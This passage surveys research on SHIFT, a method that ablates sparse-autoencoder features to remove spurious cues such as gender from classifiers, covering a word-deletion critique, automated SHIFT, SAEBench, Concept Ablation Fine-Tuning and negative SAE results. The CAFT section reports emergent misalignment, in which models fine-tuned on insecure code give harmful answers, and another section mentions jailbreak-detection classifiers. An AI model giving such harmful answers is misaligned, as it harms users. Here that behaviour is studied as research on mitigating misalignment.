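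The critic then trained a linear classifier on layer 1 of Pythia without using SAEs, after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data. It reached 93.7% accuracy on professions and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining (93.1% and 89.0%). A classifier trained only on a different language model's embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion, so the task hardly needs a language model's processing.

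The result depends on the layer. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gave only 86.5% on professions, well below SHIFT with retraining. The critic does not explain how a user without balanced data would know to prefer layer 1. The deleted words also did not include first names, which may have left some gender information available to later layers. Even so, a user who knows about the cue can match SHIFT's result on Pythia by deleting a short list of words and using an earlier layer.

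Word deletion was an obvious baseline because De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried it in the paper that introduced the dataset. They deleted first names and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "mr". Their occupation classifiers kept about the same overall accuracy, and the gaps between how often they recognised men and women in the same occupation shrank, though large gaps remained for some occupations. Classifiers trained to predict gender from the remaining text were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance is 50%. Without the explicit words, the neural network also put more attention on substitutes such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

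These findings fit the critic's result if the remaining gender signal is weak compared with the vocabulary that separates nurses from professors, so that a classifier would gain little accuracy from using it. Marks and colleagues tested only professors and nurses. Physicians and surgeons would be a harder pair, since their biographies are more alike and their gender balance differs. SHIFT might beat word deletion on that pair, because a general feature for female-related words could cover substitutes that a word list misses.

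### The reply

Samuel Marks accepted the main criticism in a comment on the post. He still thinks the experiment shows that SHIFT works as intended, because the ablations could have left enough gender information for the retrained head to learn the same thing again, but did not. However, the word-deletion result refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods on this task.

He declined to argue that SHIFT would work where deleting words fails. SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it was essentially equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case both methods would fail in the same cases. He saw "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, partly from the Pythia results without embedding features and partly from the Gemma-2-2B results.

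On Gemma, SHIFT with retraining came within 0.2 points of the oracle on the worst group without using embedding features. Marks and colleagues left these out because the available embedding SAEs were experimental and had only about 4,000 features. SHIFT therefore does not depend on embedding features in general, even though they accounted for most of its effect in Pythia. But a feature in a later layer can also respond mainly to "she" or "her", and removing it may have much the same effect as deleting those words. To find out whether SHIFT does more than that, someone would have to compare it with word deletion on Gemma, or on a cue that no short list of words captures. The critic's experiments were mostly on Pythia.

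Marks also said that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person must know about a cue before deleting its words. He called this a more minor point, and in another comment he said he was not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious cues. The experiment impressed him because a person could remove a known cue without any labelled data that isolate it. The experiment could not properly test discovery, because the people who judged the features had themselves made gender the spurious cue.

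## Later versions of SHIFT and comparisons with simpler methods

SHIFT is hard to repeat on many models, tasks and SAEs because a person has to judge every feature. Can Rager and Samuel Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, automated it with Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They wanted to measure the quality of SAEs rather than correct classifiers. If an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features, ablating the gender features should make a biased classifier much better at predicting professions.

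### A language model in place of the person

The automated version trains a linear classifier on biased data, as before, but does not trace a circuit through the model. The classifier reads the same activation that the SAE rewrites, so a simple formula gives each feature's influence on it:

influence = (v · P) × (mean activation on one class − mean activation on the other)

Here v is the feature's direction and P is the classifier's list of weights. For example, suppose v · P is 0.5 and the feature's average activation is 2.0 on nurses and 0.4 on professors (made-up numbers). The averages differ by 1.6, so the feature's influence is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

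Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then judges the most influential features. For each feature, it receives five texts on which the feature is most active and the five tokens the feature makes most likely. It rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list, and the method ablates the features rated unrelated to the intended concept. Claude often missed real relations, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation.

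The researchers refined the judge's instructions by labelling 60 examples by hand and examining where the judge disagreed with their labels. Afterwards, the judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these values indicate moderate agreement. Agreement may be lower on new features if the researchers measured it on the same 60 examples they used to refine the instructions.

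The test then scores the SAE by how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieves:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended labels. The original SHIFT results before retraining give scores of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 for Gemma. After retraining, both scores would be about 1. The automated test has no retraining step, so it can give a low score even when the ablation removed the spurious cue, as SHIFT's ablation on Gemma probably did.

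### What the automated test found

The researchers added a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and Amazon reviews, in which the type of product and the reviewer's opinion are the two signals. They also repeated the original professor and nurse test on Pythia-70M with SAEs at different places in the model:

| Where the SAEs were | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 59 |
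| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88 |
| Embedding only | 86 |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84 |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81 |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79 |
| One TopK SAE, layer 4 residual stream | 90 |

All but the last used SAEs of the original type. The embedding result matches what the Alignment Forum critic later reported. A single TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature activations, did slightly better than the whole original set. Tracing effects through many layers therefore seems unnecessary for this task, as Yin and colleagues also found with CircuitLasso.

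On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers had trouble producing a biased classifier. When they trained it on large batches of examples, it hardly picked up gender, and even with smaller batches it relied mainly on profession. They therefore reversed the test by ablating profession features and measuring how much better the classifier predicted gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% on professors and nurses. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it no longer resembles correcting a faulty classifier. The difficulty of producing a biased classifier also suggests that the damage done by a perfectly correlated cue depends a good deal on how the classifier is trained.

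SAE scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, so the researchers recommended a faster variant without the judge. It trains a separate classifier to predict gender and ablates the features that most influence that classifier. The variant takes seconds and ranks SAEs in much the same order. However, it is the same method as the original "feature skyline". It requires knowing the cue in advance and having labels for it, so it does not test the claim that SHIFT works without that knowledge.

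Dropping the judge also has a drawback. A related test checks whether ablating the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Without the judge, an untrained SAE did relatively well on this test. About 9,000 of its features were active at once, and the researchers think this explains its score.

### SAEBench and later uses

The variant without a judge became the standard one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), again including Marks, used it in *SAEBench* as "Spurious Correlation Removal", one of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases, and focused on ablating 20 features, a number that a person could realistically inspect.

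Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best on this test in Gemma-2-2B, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. Most of the other designs did worse as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits a broad concept such as gender into many narrow features, so that no small group of them covers the concept. If so, the largest SAE available is not necessarily the best choice for SHIFT. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent such concepts less clearly.

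Researchers now use the test to support new ways of training SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, reports that its method consistently beat standard SAEs on Pythia-160M. However, a method can beat a standard SAE and still score low. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs for Pythia-70M and ablated the 20 features most closely tied to gender. The score for professors and nurses was 0.066 when each SAE learned to reconstruct what the earlier ones had missed, compared with 0.047 for one large SAE with the same total number of features. Eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights scored 0.021, which may be because they contained many similar gender features and 20 ablations could not remove them all.

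The first result is an improvement, as Gadgil and colleagues say, but it closes less than 7% of the gap to the oracle. The original SHIFT closed 86% of the gap on the same model by ablating 55 features in many places. When every SAE nearly fails, their ranking is weak evidence of which one would be useful for SHIFT.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a finished classifier. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, or CAFT, instead prevents a language model from using an unwanted concept while it learns a new task. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, and Marks is a co-author here too. The method has three steps:

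1. Find directions in the model's activations that stand for concepts it should not use. A person judges candidate directions by reading the texts on which they are strongest.
2. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations and gradients, so that it has to learn the task by other means.
3. Run the resulting model normally, with no ablation.

The removal is a projection, which differs from setting a feature to zero. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the activation was (3.4, 2.3) and the feature for female names was (1, 0), with an activation of 1. Setting the feature to zero gave (2.4, 2.3). Projecting out the feature's direction gives (0, 2.3), because it removes everything along that direction, including the 1.8 that came from the nursing feature. Projection is therefore more thorough, but it also removes more of what other features contribute.

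The candidate directions come from SAEs or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For PCA, the researchers first fine-tune the model normally, then analyse the differences between its activations and those of the original model. Both methods use only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, never data from the situations in which the researchers later test the model.

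One of the three tasks concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues found directions that were active on text about crime, violence or secrets, and removed them during fine-tuning. With PCA directions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. SAE features helped less. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version reports a tenfold reduction overall, with no loss of performance on the training task.

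The comparisons for CAFT are better than those in the original SHIFT experiment. Training on fewer examples of insecure code could also have reduced misalignment, because the model learned less, but CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained this way when both wrote equally insecure code. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random directions or the top-ranked directions taken without inspection. The comparison with top-ranked directions is the better evidence that human judgement adds something. It is close to ablating the whole circuit, a control that nobody ran in the biographies test.

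In the other two tasks, a cue predicts the answer in all of the training data but points to the wrong answer in the test data. In one, the model must choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically and ignore the link between gender and profession. In the other, it sees two multiple-choice questions at once and must learn which one to answer. On these tasks, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features did better than PCA directions.

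CAFT failed when the researchers could not separate the two concepts, for example when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. An earlier workshop version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), used only SAE features. It succeeded in 10 of 16 combinations of questions and eliminated the gender cue in the pronoun task.

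Casademunt and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to bypass the projection or learn another unwanted rule that nobody thought to block. For emergent misalignment, they expect training on examples of good behaviour would probably work better where such examples exist. CAFT, like SHIFT, is meant for cases where they do not. CAFT extends SHIFT's idea from small linear classifiers to the training of whole models, but PCA's success in the most realistic task shows that the idea does not depend on SAEs.

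### SAE features against ordinary classifiers

Some of the same researchers have also published the main negative results about SAEs. Nanda, a co-author of automated SHIFT, SAEBench and CAFT, supervised *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), though none of the original SHIFT authors took part. Kantamneni and colleagues count SHIFT among the few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, along with work by Smith and Brinkmann that identified misaligned features in a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer). They object that each of these studies examined a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

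Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either SAE features or the model's ordinary activations. They expected SAE features to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. They mostly used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, as a practitioner would, and adding SAE classifiers to the options did not improve test results on average. Where the training data could not guide that choice, they compared the methods directly, and SAE classifiers again did no better.

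They also tried something close to SHIFT. On three tasks with changed test data, they took a classifier that used eight features, had one language model describe the features and had another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight. Both gains were small compared with the loss caused by changing the test data, so spurious features did not seem to be the main problem.

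In one of these tasks, the top feature responded to mentions of living rooms, the concept the classifier had to detect. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. A person using SHIFT would have kept this feature. SHIFT can remove features irrelevant to the task, but it does not help when a relevant feature works only on the kind of text seen in training.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying). Linear classifiers on ordinary activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear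 classifier trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team later made SAE research a lower priority.

This is less directly relevant to SHIFT because its classifier still takes the model's full activations as input, including the SAE errors. The classifier can therefore use information that the SAE misses, but any gender information in the errors also remains.

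SHIFT depends more on whether people can interpret features, and a high interpretability score may also mean less than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared normal SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random during training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned component of length 0.6, so "random" is too strong a word for that version. The paper did not run SHIFT on these SAEs. Doing so would show whether the method needs well-learned features or only features that look readable.

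### Erasing a known concept

Linear concept erasure is the obvious alternative to SHIFT when the cue is known and labelled. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the main methods. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the classifier's direction out of the activations, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the concept. LEACE, a later method, provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept. Neither method needs an SAE or a person to interpret features.

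Marks and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison because the methods need disambiguating labels. That objection holds for the ambiguous biographies, because erasing whatever predicts gender would also erase whatever predicts profession. But *Bias in Bios* has gender labels for 26 other occupations. Someone could use those biographies to learn how to erase gender, apply the same erasure to the professors and nurses, and retrain the head on the biased data. This would need no labelled male nurses or female professors, and would show how much SHIFT gains from SAE features once the cue is known. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* does not make this comparison either, because its aim was to rank SAEs, not to improve on existing erasure methods.

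### Finding a cue nobody knew about

Erasure requires knowing which cue to remove. When the cue is unknown, the critical studies offer more support for SAEs. Smith and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets. Using the SAE classifiers, they quickly found that the datasets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before running the comparison. This also helped the ordinary classifiers, which might otherwise have learned the same cues, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

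Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One feature separated the two fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found that they could have reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it was most active. They still see a practical advantage in SAEs, because tools for describing the features already exist. They also think SAEs may help by revealing several cues separately, whereas an ordinary classifier gives only one overall direction. The biographies experiment could not test whether researchers would notice a cue they had not planted, but in both of these studies they did. They then corrected the data or left the classifier alone, rather than ablating the features as SHIFT would.
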